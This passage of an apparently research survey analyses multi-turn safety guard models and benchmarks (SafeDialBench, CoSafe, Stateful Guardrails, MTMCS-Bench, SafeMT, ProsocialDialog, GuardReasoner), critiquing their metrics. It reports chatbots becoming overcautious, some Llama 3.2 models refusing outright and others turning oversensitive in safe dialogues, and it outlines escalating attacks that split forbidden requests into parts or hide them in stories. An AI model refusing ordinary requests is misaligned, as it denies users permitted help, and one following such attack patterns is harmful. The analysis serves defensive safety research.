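| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Tokens per conversation | 3,020–3,231 | 173–176 | 174–177 | 285–288 |

Compression cut the input by more than 90% in every case but helped only one of the nine combinations, Qwen3Guard with hyphens. Kim highlights this combination as the best compromise between accuracy and efficiency.

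That result is hard to trust. The hyphenated and numbered lists contain the same messages, yet recall drops from 93.8% to 33.6% when numbers replace the hyphens. The conversation's content can't explain the drop, so it probably comes from quirks of the fine-tuning. The main test also measures only recall, which would reach 100% if a guard flagged everything. Kim measured false alarms on a smaller test, where Llama Guard wrongly flagged about one of 93 harmless conversations formatted as hyphenated lists. But that was a different model, and its recall fell from 98% on that test to 24% on SafeDialBench.

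The compressed method also saves less in training than Kim's figures suggest. Kim reports 169,000 tokens for the compressed method and 15.7 million for the full one, a 93-fold reduction. Almost half of the larger figure comes from generating chatbot replies, which some datasets already include. The rest comes from using a separate training example for every stage of each conversation, while the compressed method uses one example per conversation. A guard trained with the compressed method is therefore not trained on unfinished conversations, which it would need in order to stop one in time.

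Without the replies, the guard also can't detect whether the chatbot helped or refused, and Kim acknowledges that the method may miss a chatbot that is starting to comply. OpenAI's safety summaries, described earlier, also compress the history, but they use a model to select which facts to keep.

### Keeping a running state

Instead of rereading old turns, a classifier can update a small record of the conversation after each one. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes this for what it terms conversational risk accumulation, in which acceptable-looking turns add up to harm. Its software calculates three signals:

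- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening. The software represents both as vectors and computes one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they point the same way.
- **Accumulation** measures how much the chatbot has revealed about each person, organisation or place, with more weight for sensitive details. The share of a profile that is known is squared, so half a profile counts as a quarter and a nearly complete one counts almost fully.
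- **Compliance** measures whether the chatbot has been refusing less often over the last few turns.

A weighted average of the three signals barely works. Its AUROC was 0.598 on the first version of the paper's own benchmark, where 0.5 is guessing. The better detector, CRA-Net, feeds the signals into a small neural network together with five other numbers, including the length of the reply and the score from an existing single-turn filter. If **x**ₜ contains the eight numbers for turn *t*, the network computes

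**h**ₜ = GRU(**x**ₜ, **h**ₜ₋₁) and *p*ₜ = σ(**w** · **h**ₜ + *b*)

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) combines the new numbers with its memory of the earlier turns, **h**ₜ₋₁. The second formula turns the updated memory into a risk score between 0 and 1. The memory stays the same size however long the conversation is.

In principle, CRA-Net's computing time per turn should stay constant as a conversation grows. The network itself takes 0.2 milliseconds for a conversation with eight user turns. But the published software recalculates all three signals from the start at every turn, which takes 73 milliseconds at 8 turns, 407 at 32 and 1,743 at 128. Llama Guard 3 1B took 84 milliseconds to read a whole eight-turn conversation, so CRA-Net saved almost no time at that length, although the two may not have run on the same kind of processor.

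Hierarchical encoders also work in two stages, but they learn how to summarise a turn instead of relying on hand-picked signals. One model encodes each turn as a vector, and a second model processes the sequence of vectors. This saves computation because a standard language model compares every token with the ones before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. For 20 turns of 150 tokens, comparing all pairs in the full text takes 9 million comparisons. Comparing only within turns reduces this to 450,000, plus a few hundred between the turn vectors.

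The drawback is that the first model summarises each turn before it is clear which details will matter. For example, it encodes "Yes, you should definitely do it!" as a separate vector, and the second model has to infer what "it" meant from the summaries of two turns.

| Design | Input for each check | Accuracy | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | All turns | Recall of 55% to 99% on SafeDialBench | About 3,100 tokens per conversation |
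| Compressed history | The user's messages | Recall of 17% to 94% on SafeDialBench | 173 to 288 tokens per conversation |
| Running state (CRA-Net) | Eight numbers and a memory | AUROC of 0.919 on the transfer test below | 73 ms per turn at 8 turns, 1,743 ms at 128 |
| Hierarchical encoder | One learned vector per turn | Not included in these tests | Encodes each turn once |

The recall and AUROC figures come from different tests and aren't comparable.

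### From synthetic tests to other conversations

The benchmark in *Stateful Guardrails* has 2,000 synthetic conversations, each with eight user turns. They cover five kinds of risk, such as splitting a forbidden request into parts. For each kind, half the conversations are harmful and the rest are harmless ones on similar topics. Software created the conversations by filling in templates, which GPT-4o-mini reworded for variety.

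For a more realistic test, the researchers used 750 gradually escalating attacks from the CoSafe dataset and 222 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats. All have three user turns. CRA-Net was trained only on the synthetic conversations, and neither guard model was trained on the benchmark.

| Detector | AUROC, synthetic test | AUROC, CoSafe and ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|
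| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.86 to 1.00, depending on the kind of risk | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.992 | 0.997 |

Llama Guard's near-perfect score on synthetic data didn't predict its performance elsewhere. If the researchers used its safe-or-unsafe labels as scores, AUROC equals (1 + recall − false positive rate)/2, so a value of 0.695 would mean that recall was only 39 percentage points above the false positive rate. The model tested was the smallest Llama Guard 3, so the result may not apply to the larger versions or to Llama Guard 4.

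Qwen3Guard's high score of 0.997 may not reflect how well it uses earlier turns, because the attacks and the harmless chats came from different sources. A guard could tell most of them apart just by noticing that one group is about harmful subjects. Running the same guards on only the last user message would show how much the earlier turns contributed.

One of the figures for Qwen3Guard must also be wrong. According to the same table, the guard flags 100% of the harmless chats at the threshold for 90% recall. A detector that has to flag every harmless chat to reach 90% recall can't have an AUROC above 0.95.

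*Stateful Guardrails* describes the CoSafe attacks as human-authored, but the version it used has "all rollouts" in its name. A rollout is usually model-generated text, so at least the chatbot's side probably wasn't written by humans. The test still shows what happens when the source of the conversations changes, but it is less convincing as a comparison between synthetic and human writing.

CRA-Net ranked the conversations fairly well, but the threshold chosen on synthetic data to catch 90% of harmful conversations caught only 20.7% of the CoSafe attacks, while wrongly flagging 1.8% of the harmless chats. Catching 90% of the attacks would have meant wrongly flagging 16.2% of the harmless chats.

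A variant of CRA-Net has extra training to discourage it from learning features specific to each kind of risk. It reached an AUROC of 0.929 on the same test, but its results are very sensitive to the threshold. It flagged all of 1,000 ShareGPT chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The paper recommends the higher threshold and reports that it raises recall on the synthetic test from 90% to 100%. Raising a threshold can't increase recall on the same data, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

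CRA-Net is also weak on kinds of risk it hasn't seen in training. When it was trained on four of the five kinds and tested on the fifth, its average AUROC was 0.628. When the held-out kind was requests split into parts, its AUROC was 0.339, so harmless conversations usually got higher risk scores than harmful ones.

### When length gives the answer away

In the full CoSafe collection, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so a program that only counted turns would separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

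The weighted average of the three signals had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this collection. When the researchers compared the same attacks with 132 harmless ShareGPT chats that also had three user turns, the AUROC fell to 0.083, meaning that a random harmless chat scored higher than a random attack about 92% of the time. They explain that the drift signal reacts to changes of subject, which are common in ordinary chats, while an attack can stay on one subject throughout.

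Many conversations in CoSafe's comparison group are direct attacks, so a detector that correctly recognises them as harmful would lose points. GPT-4o-mini read the full conversations and scored only 0.659.

To stop CRA-Net from using conversation length, the researchers penalised it when the number of turns could be recovered from its memory. The penalty raised AUROC from 0.881 to 0.993 on the first version of their benchmark but lowered it from 0.931 to 0.829 on a reworded version. Every conversation in both versions has eight user turns, so neither result shows that the penalty removes a bias towards long conversations.

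Conversations matched on number of turns can still differ in number of words. CRA-Net takes the length of each reply as an input, so it could still use any difference in reply length between ShareGPT and CoSafe. A careful test would report how well turn counts and word counts alone predict the label.

### The same question after a different history

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs safe and unsafe conversations about images, each with three user messages. It has 12,032 dialogues of two types.

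In the first type, harmful intent emerges gradually. In one example, the image shows hikers near the edge of a cliff. The user asks what one of them is doing, then how close people are standing to the edge. The last question is which part of the rock might give way under weight in the unsafe version, and what safety equipment the hikers need in the safe version.

In the second type, the user's aim is clear from the start. The unsafe version opens with the user saying they want to hurt someone, and the safe version opens with a question about precautions. The next two questions are the same in both versions, as in the stricter test proposed earlier for replies, so a model can only determine the right label from the history.

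Liu and colleagues removed dialogues in which any single turn was directly unsafe. But this filter can't have applied fully to the second type, where the unsafe version opens with an explicit harmful aim. A guard could pass that part of the test by retaining that opening message. The first type comes closer to testing for harm that builds up over several turns, although its last message can still contain clues.

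The benchmark tests chatbots, not guard models. After each dialogue, the chatbot had to pick which of four descriptions matched the user's real intent, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Chatbot | Gradual, unsafe | Gradual, safe | Stated at start, unsafe | Stated at start, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 77.3% | 96.0% | 73.0% |
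| Qwen3-VL 32B | 56.1% | 93.7% | 84.5% | 89.7% |

All three models recognised harmful intent much better when the user had stated it. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at recognising harmful intent and the worst at recognising innocent intent. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better on both.

Liu and colleagues also tried five defences on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B. Although they call these guardrails, the methods prompt the chatbot, steer its word choices or have it check its own answer. One prompting method, Defensive Prompt Patch, raised the average safety score from 2.87 to 4.05 out of 5 when the user had stated a harmful aim. But the chatbot's accuracy at identifying that aim fell from 76.2% to 54.0%, so it had apparently become more cautious without understanding the conversations better.

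### Warning the chatbot instead of blocking

A guard can pass on what it has inferred from a conversation and leave the reply to the chatbot. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, built a moderator of this kind for conversations with images:

1. The moderator reads the dialogue and the image.
2. It writes out the harmful request that it thinks the user is working towards, and names the type of situation, such as financial advice.
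3. Software looks up the safety rules for that situation.
4. The chatbot receives the rules and the suspected request as instructions before it answers.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, as a moderator using 7,000 examples. It reduced unsafe replies more than LlavaGuard, a guard trained on single questions and answers. Most of the chatbots became clearly safer, but the two LLaVA-NeXT models did not. The moderator can only help if the chatbot follows the instructions it receives.

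*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) uses a similar moderator for text. The moderator first reasons about the conversation. If it detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message before the chatbot answers.

Zhu and colleagues developed their moderator because chatbots gave more unsafe replies in longer dialogues. They had language models expand each of 2,000 harmful requests into dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns. GPT-4o's share of unsafe replies rose from 15.4% for the request alone to 35.8% after two turns and 50.8% after eight. Gemini 2.0 Flash's share rose from 17.5% to 32.2% and then 42.8%.

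Length may not be the only cause. The team edited refusals out of the generated dialogues, so a longer dialogue gave the chatbot more examples of an assistant cooperating. Some dialogues also hid the request behind a story or a change of subject. A comparison with equally long but neutral histories would separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

### Harmless turns after worrying ones

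A guard that uses context can also make the opposite error and flag a harmless message because of what came before it. For example, if a nurse asks about overdoses and then requests a birthday poem, a guard that gives too much weight to the earlier questions would block the poem.

The examples for SafeMT's moderator all come from harmful requests, so it has little opportunity to learn that a conversation can be innocent. Zhu and colleagues report that the added instructions made some chatbots too cautious, especially the two Llama 3.2 models, which sometimes refused to answer altogether. The drift signal in *Stateful Guardrails* has a related flaw, since it treats an ordinary change of subject as a sign of risk.

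*MTMCS-Bench* provides some evidence from chatbots. The safe and unsafe versions of a gradual dialogue share their first two questions, so if a chatbot refuses to answer the last question in the safe version, the earlier ones may be the reason. Liu and colleagues found that chatbots often became oversensitive and less helpful in safe dialogues. However, the helpfulness score also falls when an answer is wrong or irrelevant, so it doesn't show how often earlier turns caused a refusal.

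The synthetic results are more encouraging for guard models, since Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard almost always scored harmful conversations higher than harmless ones on similar topics. But AUROC measures only this ranking, so a guard with a high AUROC could still flag many harmless conversations.

A direct test would place the same harmless message after a neutral history, after an innocent history on a sensitive subject, and after an openly harmful request. The difference in false alarms between the first two cases would measure how much the sensitive subject alone raises the false alarm rate. Whether a flag in the third case is a false alarm depends partly on policy, because an operator may want to end a conversation after a serious threat even if the next message is harmless.

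## What did the rationales in ProsocialDialog add?

The labels in BAD and DiaSafety record whether a message is unsafe, but not why the annotators thought so. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) added these reasons. In each of its 58,137 dialogues, three annotators labelled every turn by one of the two speakers and wrote a one-sentence, free-form rationale for each label, producing 497,043 labels and as many rationales. However, Canary, the classifier released with the dataset, learned to generate rules of thumb instead of these rationales, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether rationales help to detect unsafe messages.

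### How the dialogues were made

Chatbots of the time often ignored unsafe messages or went along with them, and Kim and colleagues wanted examples of better replies. In each dialogue, one speaker has done or plans to do something wrong, and a guide tries to change their mind. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote the first speaker's lines. The team used it because it let them collect far more dialogues and because they thought it stressful and unethical to have people play a spiteful character again and again.

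The team built the dialogues in five steps:

1. They took opening situations from three existing collections. Social Chemistry, which includes situations from Reddit and an advice column, supplied 62% of them. Another 21% were toxic or stereotyping posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and 17% were short descriptions of clearly wrong actions from a benchmark called ETHICS.
2. GPT-3 drafted the first three turns. It rewrote the short descriptions in the first person, asked a question as the guide and then answered it as the first speaker.
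3. A crowd-worker chose or wrote one or two rules of thumb that fitted the situation, and wrote the guide's next reply based on them.
4. GPT-3 answered, and a worker replied again, up to a total of six turns. Workers also had to correct at least one turn in each dialogue.
5. Three workers labelled each of the first speaker's turns and gave their reasons.

Before the labelling, three workers checked each dialogue for incoherence and inappropriate advice. At least one worker objected to 13.9% of the dialogues, but two or more objected to only 1.6%. This gap suggests that even selected workers often disagree about what makes good advice. Kim and colleagues revised every dialogue that any worker objected to.

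### Labels for what the chatbot should do next

Most safety labels describe a message. The labels in ProsocialDialog also indicate what kind of reply it calls for:

- **Casual** means that the chatbot can carry on normally.
- **Needs caution** covers behaviour that is rude, biased, unethical or otherwise problematic, where the chatbot should try to guide the speaker towards something better.
- **Needs intervention** covers medical problems, self-harm and imminent danger, where a person should step in and a chatbot's advice isn't enough.

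The safety labels apply to individual turns, judged in context, and cover 165,681 turns, exactly half of the dataset. The guide's replies have no safety labels, so a classifier trained on the data learns to judge a user rather than a chatbot. Together's *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B v1*, a moderation model trained mainly on ProsocialDialog, nevertheless checks both the user's questions and the chatbot's answers.

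Kim and colleagues didn't use a majority vote to combine the three annotators' labels. If *i* annotators voted for intervention and *k* for caution, the final label follows from these two numbers:

| Votes for intervention (*i*) | Votes for caution (*k*) | Final label | Share of labelled turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Casual | 17% |
| 0 | 1 | Possibly needs caution | 13% |
| 0 | 2 | Probably needs caution | 15% |
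| 0 | 3 | Needs caution | 42% |
| 1 or more | Any | Needs intervention | 13% |

One vote is enough to label a turn as needing intervention, even if the other two annotators disagree, because missing an emergency could be disastrous. Under a majority vote, only 6% of turns would get this label, so about half of the intervention labels depend on one annotator's vote. Mistakes also add up across annotators. If each annotator wrongly voted for intervention on 2% of turns, up to 6% of turns would get the label by mistake.

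The middle grades preserve disagreement that a majority vote would hide. A turn that one annotator in three finds problematic is labeled "possibly needs caution" instead of "casual". Kim and colleagues call the agreement between annotators good, which seems generous because Krippendorff's alpha for their votes was 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

#### How a label changes during a dialogue

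The examples on Together's page appear to come from two dialogues of this kind, with the guide's replies removed. In one, the speaker first wants to call in sick, which is labeled casual. The label changes to "possibly needs caution" when the speaker says they hate the job and don't want to go, and it stays the same when they say they want to quit. Under the voting rule, one vote was enough to change the label from casual.

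The other example starts with a remark that someone is in the wrong section of the "Stormfront bus", named after a white supremacist website. This remark is labeled "needs caution". In the next turn, the speaker accuses an unnamed group of doing terrible things and getting away with it. The speaker wants to "do something about these people", and the expected label is now "needs intervention". Without the earlier remark, the second message could be about corrupt officials.

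Labels in ProsocialDialog can also become milder, going from needing caution to casual when the speaker accepts the guide's advice and promises to behave. But Kim and colleagues found no dialogue that went from needing intervention to casual, because they had told annotators that a chatbot's reply can't resolve such a situation. A classifier trained on these labels may therefore learn to keep flagging a dialogue after an emergency, whatever the speaker says next. That may be sensible after a threat of suicide, but it means the annotation instructions decided how to label a harmless message that follows a worrying one.

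### Reasons and rules of thumb

One complete entry in the dataset's public repository shows how the two kinds of explanation differ. In the fifth turn of a dialogue, the speaker says they want to make someone's life miserable and might threaten him "with this". The three annotators gave these labels and reasons:

| Label | Reason |
|---|---|
| Needs caution | "They don't care how their actions would hurt the other person." |
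| Needs intervention | "Did not listen to the advice and plans to threaten the classmate." |
| Needs intervention | "Now the speaker is thinking of threatening his classmate." |

The final label is "needs intervention". The entry also has two rules of thumb, that it's wrong to threaten someone and that you should look out for others.

The reasons contain information that the rules lack. The speaker's message doesn't mention a classmate or any advice, so the second annotator must have taken both from earlier turns. The reasons also suggest why the annotators disagreed. The one who voted for caution wrote about the speaker's attitude, while the other two wrote about the planned threat. The rule against threats applies to this message, but it would apply equally to a threat made in the first turn, and it doesn't indicate why one annotator chose a milder label.

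The reasons and the rules of thumb also have different origins. Annotators wrote a reason for every labelled turn, including casual ones, to justify the label they had just chosen. The rules came earlier, from the workers who wrote the guide's replies, and casual turns have none. These workers wrote about 60% of the rules themselves and picked the rest from suggestions. For dialogues based on Social Chemistry, the suggestions were the collection's existing rules for the opening situation. For ETHICS, a model generated them. For the stereotyping posts, the team put a phrase such as "It's wrong to think" in front of the stereotype. Workers therefore wrote or chose the rules mainly as a basis for the guide's replies, not to explain the labels.

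Kim and colleagues collected the rationales because a label alone doesn't show why an annotator chose it. They also expected the rationales to make the annotations more credible and transparent. Both benefits help people studying the dataset, even if no classifier learns from the rationales.

The published entry also shows that a reply can fail to match its label. Three annotators' votes produced the label "needs intervention", but the guide asks the speaker to stop and to help the classmate, without suggesting that anyone else get involved. The replies were written before the labelling, so the worker who wrote this one couldn't have known the label.

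### Did rules of thumb make Canary more accurate?

Canary is based on T5-large, a Google language model that reads one text and generates another. Its input is the conversation so far, *c*. It generates a safety label, *s*, followed by the relevant rules of thumb, *r*, or by nothing if the label is "casual". Kim and colleagues trained it to give a high probability to the correct combination of label and rules, which has two parts:

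*p*(*s*, *r* | *c*) = *p*(*s* | *c*) × *p*(*r* | *s*, *c*)

The first part is the probability of the label given the conversation, and the second is the probability of the rules once the model has chosen the label. Because the label comes first, the rules can't affect the label for a new conversation. They could help only indirectly, if training the model to write them improved how it interprets conversations.

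The team trained three versions of Canary, each starting from a T5 model that had already learned from a different collection of moral judgements. They compared these with models trained to output only a label:

| Model | Earlier training on safety or morality | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 68.4% |
| BAD classifier | Adversarial chats with bots | 72.1% |
| BERT | None | 72.8% |
| T5-large | None | 73.4% |
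| Canary | Social Chemistry | 73.1% |
| Canary | Moral Integrity Corpus | 74.0% |
| Canary | Delphi | 77.1% |

Delphi is a model trained on 1.7 million ethical judgements of everyday situations. The version of Canary that started from Delphi beat the plain T5 by 3.7 points of accuracy. The version that started from Social Chemistry was 0.3 points worse than T5, a difference that could easily be chance. The test set has roughly 25,000 labelled turns, so each accuracy has a margin of error of at least half a point.

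All three versions of Canary learned to write rules of thumb, so the rules can't explain the 3.9-point gap between the best and worst versions. The gap must come from the earlier training or from luck in the training runs. Familiarity with the material doesn't seem to be enough, since Social Chemistry gave Canary no advantage even though it supplied most of the dialogues' opening situations. Delphi's many explicit verdicts on right and wrong may have been more useful preparation, which is roughly how Kim and colleagues interpret the result.

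The comparison with T5 comes closest to testing the rules themselves. But the Social Chemistry version of Canary differs from T5 in its earlier training as well as in its output, and one difference could have helped while the other hurt. The T5 baseline may also have learned to write rules. Kim and colleagues describe fine-tuning T5 to generate the labels, but a fine-tuned T5 also appears in their test of how well models write rules of thumb, and both results could have come from the same model.

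A proper test would train three copies of Delphi, one on the labels alone, one on the labels and the rules, and one on the labels and the annotators' reasons. The published comparison includes only the second, so it can't show whether the rules improved the label predictions. It also provides no evidence about the reasons, because none of the models was trained to write them.

Das and Srihari (2024), in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, repeated the Canary recipe with the smaller T5-base and reached 76.7%, almost the same as the original. They also gave a second classifier the same earlier training but had it output only a label, and it reached 79.2%. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model does better without the rules, because the second classifier chose only between "social" and "not social", while the first chose among five labels. Confusing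 neighbouring grades of caution therefore counted as an error only for the first.

#### What 77% accuracy means

A classifier that always predicted "needs caution" would be correct about 42% of the time, so Canary learned a lot from the data. But the voting rule makes perfect accuracy impossible, because the middle grades depend partly on which three people judged a turn.

Suppose 70% of potential annotators would vote for caution on a turn and 30% would consider it casual. If three annotators were picked at random, all three would vote for caution 34% of the time, exactly two would 44% of the time, and one or none would 22% of the time. A classifier that estimated the 70% exactly would answer "probably needs caution", the label for two votes, and still be wrong 56% of the time. At least 28% of the turns in the dataset had a split vote, so some of Canary's errors probably come from this kind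 of disagreement.

Accuracy also treats all errors alike, so labelling a suicidal message "casual" counts the same as confusing "possibly" with "probably". An operator would need the recall for "needs intervention" and the false positive rate on casual turns, but a single accuracy figure doesn't include either.

ProsocialDialog's mix of labels is also far from that of ordinary conversation, with 83% of labelled turns marked as something other than casual. When Das and Srihari applied a classifier trained on the dataset to four collections of everyday chats, it labelled 4% to 10% of the utterances as non-casual, and some of these were presumably false alarms. Kim and colleagues added conversations from three such collections to Canary's training data as casual examples, which should reduce false alarms.

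### Steering replies with rules of thumb

The rules were more clearly useful for writing replies. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3 and Instruct GPT-3 (a version trained to follow instructions) continue 600 conversations that Canary had classified as needing caution or intervention. They prompted the models either with the conversation alone or with the conversation and a statement that the next speaker was trying to gently explain the rule of thumb Canary had generated.

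Crowd-workers then compared the two replies. They preferred the one written with Canary's rule two to three times as often as the other, both overall and for encouraging good behaviour. With the rules, the original GPT-3 was about as good overall as Instruct GPT-3 without them, even though Instruct GPT-3 had received much more training.

Part of this improvement may come from the instruction to explain something gently, regardless of the rule being explained. A third condition, with a general instruction to object politely, would have separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of the rule. The experiment also covers only conversations that Canary had flagged, so it doesn't show how a mistaken flag would affect a harmless conversation.

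The team also tested rules of thumb on Prost, a chatbot it trained on ProsocialDialog and several collections of ordinary chats. One version generates only a reply, and another generates a rule of thumb as well. Judges preferred the version with rules in 29.6% of comparisons and the version without them in 21.9%, and called the rest a tie. When asked only which reply better encouraged good behaviour, they saw no difference in about 70% of comparisons. The rules helped Prost much less than they helped GPT-3, possibly because Prost had already learned from thousands of examples how to object to bad behaviour.

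#### More disagreement, more apparent offence

The rules also had a side effect. Kim and colleagues tested both versions of Prost on 2,000 conversations from Reddit, using a word list and automatic classifiers to score the output:

| Model | Contains listed words | Classified as offensive | Agrees with the user | Disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost, reply only | 4.7% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 14.8% |
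| Prost, rule and reply | 13.3% | 19.3% | 4.6% | 38.7% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

Prost disagreed with users far more often when it also generated rules, but the share of its replies classified as offensive tripled. The classifier probably mistook some rules for insults, because a rule against an offensive statement has to mention it. For example, a rule against comparing gay people to animals contains the same words as the comparison, and a classifier that handles negation badly may label it offensive. Kim and colleagues give this explanation, but they don't report having people check the flagged replies, so some may really have been offensive.

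Instruct GPT-3 had the lowest offensiveness score but hardly ever disagreed, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the chatbot that objects least. Offensiveness scores could also be misleading for written rationales, since a rationale for a hate speech label often has to repeat the hateful idea. An operator who runs a second safety classifier over the rationales should expect false alarms.

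#### A rule still has to be applied

A model can generate the right rule and still apply it incorrectly. Das and Srihari describe a speaker who plans to keep an extra $20 that a clerk handed over by mistake. The rule of thumb is that it's good to be honest. COSMO, a newer chatbot also trained on ProsocialDialog, called the plan a good idea and then added that honesty is important. Its reply left out that keeping the money would be dishonest, which a reason written about this particular speaker would probably have included.

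A generated rule can also miss the point. In another of Das and Srihari's examples, someone describes a driver in the next lane who opened the door and vomited. Their model generated the rule that it's wrong to throw up in a car. The rule matches the story's wording, but the driver needs sympathy more than correction. The usual scores for generated rules may not reveal such failures, because they measure how many words a rule shares with the one a worker chose. A well-chosen rule in different words could score lower than a badly chosen one in similar words. The best version of Canary had an F1 of 43 out of 100 on this measure.

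### Whose norms?

Kim and colleagues knew that social norms vary between cultures and limited the work to residents of the United States and Canada. Of the 212 workers, 85% answered a survey about their background. Among respondents, 73% were white, 62% leaned liberal and 20% conservative, and 62% had no religion. Nearly half had a bachelor's degree, and 97% had lived in the United States for more than ten years.

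A classifier trained on this dataset therefore learns what a fairly narrow group considers problematic. This probably matters little for threats and medical emergencies, but more for dialogues about family duties, religion or sex. The opening situations have a similar slant, since many come from English-language Reddit posts and an American advice column.

A reader in another country who sees only the label "needs caution" can't tell whether the annotators objected to a lie or to disobeying a parent. They might learn this from a written reason. But three reasons from people with similar backgrounds may all rest on the same assumption, so they can explain that group's judgement without showing how another group would judge the same turn.

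### Who has used the reasons since?

Later projects have mostly used parts of ProsocialDialog other than the rationales. Together's model outputs one of the five labels and no explanation. *SafetyBot*, a small community model, generates a label and rules of thumb, much like Canary. Meade and colleagues used the conversations without the rules or reasons, putting similar conversations in a chatbot's prompt as examples of good replies. Judges compared replies that OPT-30B, an open language model, wrote with ten such examples and with none. They found the replies written with examples more prosocial in 71% of comparisons, and those written without examples more prosocial in 9%.

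Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *InstructSafety*, trained a classifier to explain its verdicts. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, a version of T5 that follows instructions, on 39 combined datasets. The model can judge whether a text is safe, name the problem, identify the group under attack or explain why the text is unsafe. But they used ProsocialDialog's rules of thumb as the explanations for its examples, so the explanation for someone who wants to shut down a girls' club is a general rule against using gender to deny people's rights. The model also gives its verdict and its explanation in response to separate instructions. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether learning to explain made the verdicts more accurate.

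Das and Srihari seem to have made the clearest use of the annotators' reasons. They trained a chatbot to write a reason along with its reply, and it did slightly worse than the same chatbot without reasons. Its replies shared less wording with the workers' replies (a BLEU-4 score of 7.22 instead of 7.63), and a classifier flagged 24.5% of them as needing intervention, compared with 21.2%. These are averages over five runs, but the classifier agreed only moderately with human judgements in a separate check (kappa between 0.48 and 0.67, depending on the chatbot).

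The experiment also made it hard for the rationales to help. Das and Srihari gave their models only one previous turn as context, while annotators had read the whole dialogue and could write that the speaker "did not listen to the advice". A model that never receives the advice can only guess at such a rationale. The rationales could not have improved the detection of unsafe messages in this experiment either, because a separate classifier chose the safety label before the chatbot wrote anything.

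## Does writing a rationale make the verdict more accurate?

Guard models trained on written rationales are usually a few points more accurate than those trained on labels alone. Much of this gain seems to come from the training, because some of these models are about as accurate when they give a verdict without writing a rationale first. When false alarms have to be rare, writing a rationale first can make a guard miss far more unsafe messages. Most of this evidence comes from single prompts or single exchanges.

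### Three uses of a rationale

Developers can use rationales in three ways:

- **As training targets only.** The model learns from rationales during training but outputs only a label when in use.
- **As a reasoning trace.** The model writes a rationale and then gives its verdict.
- **As an explanation afterwards.** The model gives its verdict and then writes a rationale.

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. Let *x* be the input, *r* the rationale and *y* the label. A model that reasons first generates them with probability

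*p*(*r*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*r* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

When a model writes its rationale *r* before the label, the label depends on *r*, so a different rationale can lead to a different verdict. A model that explains afterwards, like Canary, predicts the label from *p*(*y* | *x*) before it writes anything else. Training a model to produce rationales changes *p*(*y* | *x*) for every later message, even if the model never writes another rationale.

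These uses can overlap. A model that learned to write explanations after its verdicts has also had rationales as training targets, so its verdicts may differ from those of a label-only model. The comparison between Canary and T5 couldn't show whether training on rationales made a difference, because Canary's earlier training differed too. To measure the effect of training, researchers need to train two models on the same messages, one with rationales and one without. They need a separate test for the effect of writing, in which they run the same model with and without a trace.

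Whether the verdict or the rationale comes first also affects speed. *RealGuard* (2026) compares several designs and, for guards that give the verdict first, measures the time to the verdict separately from the time to the rationale. Such a guard can let a harmless message through before it finishes writing the rationale.

### GuardReasoner

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained a family of guard models to write reasoning before their verdicts. The training had three steps:

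1. GPT-4o received prompts and responses from four existing safety datasets, along with the correct labels, and wrote the reasoning that leads to those labels. This produced about 127,500 examples with an average of 3.6 reasoning steps each.
2. Llama models learned to generate the reasoning followed by three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
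3. The trained model answered the training examples several times. Where some answers were right and others wrong, the researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one and trained the model to prefer the right one. Models trained on other mixtures of the data supplied more pairs.

The third step uses a method called direct preference optimization. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−α log σ(β log[*p*(right) / *p*₀(right)] − β log[*p*(wrong) / *p*₀(wrong)])

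Here *p* is the probability the model now gives to an answer, including its reasoning, and *p*₀ is the probability before this step. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. The weight α lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and is larger for examples the model got wrong more often.

The table shows F1 scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 13 benchmarks:

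| Training | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, one dataset (WildGuard) | 74.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 | 78.9 |
| Labels, all four datasets | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 67.5 |
| Rationales and labels, all four datasets | 80.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| The same, plus preference training | 81.1 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 84.0 |

With all four datasets, rationales raised the average by almost 16 points, but the label-only model was unusually weak. Adding three datasets cut its score on refusals from 87.7 to 56.6, and its average of 67.5 is below the 74.7 of a label-only model an eighth of its size. Something probably went wrong when the team combined the labels. Taking the better label-only score for each task gives an average of 80.6, which reduces the gain from rationales to 2.8 points. For harmful responses, the gain was only 0.3 points.

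Another comparison suggests an effect of similar size. WildGuard, the best label-only guard in the study, averaged 82.0, about two points below the finished GuardReasoner, although the two started from different language models.

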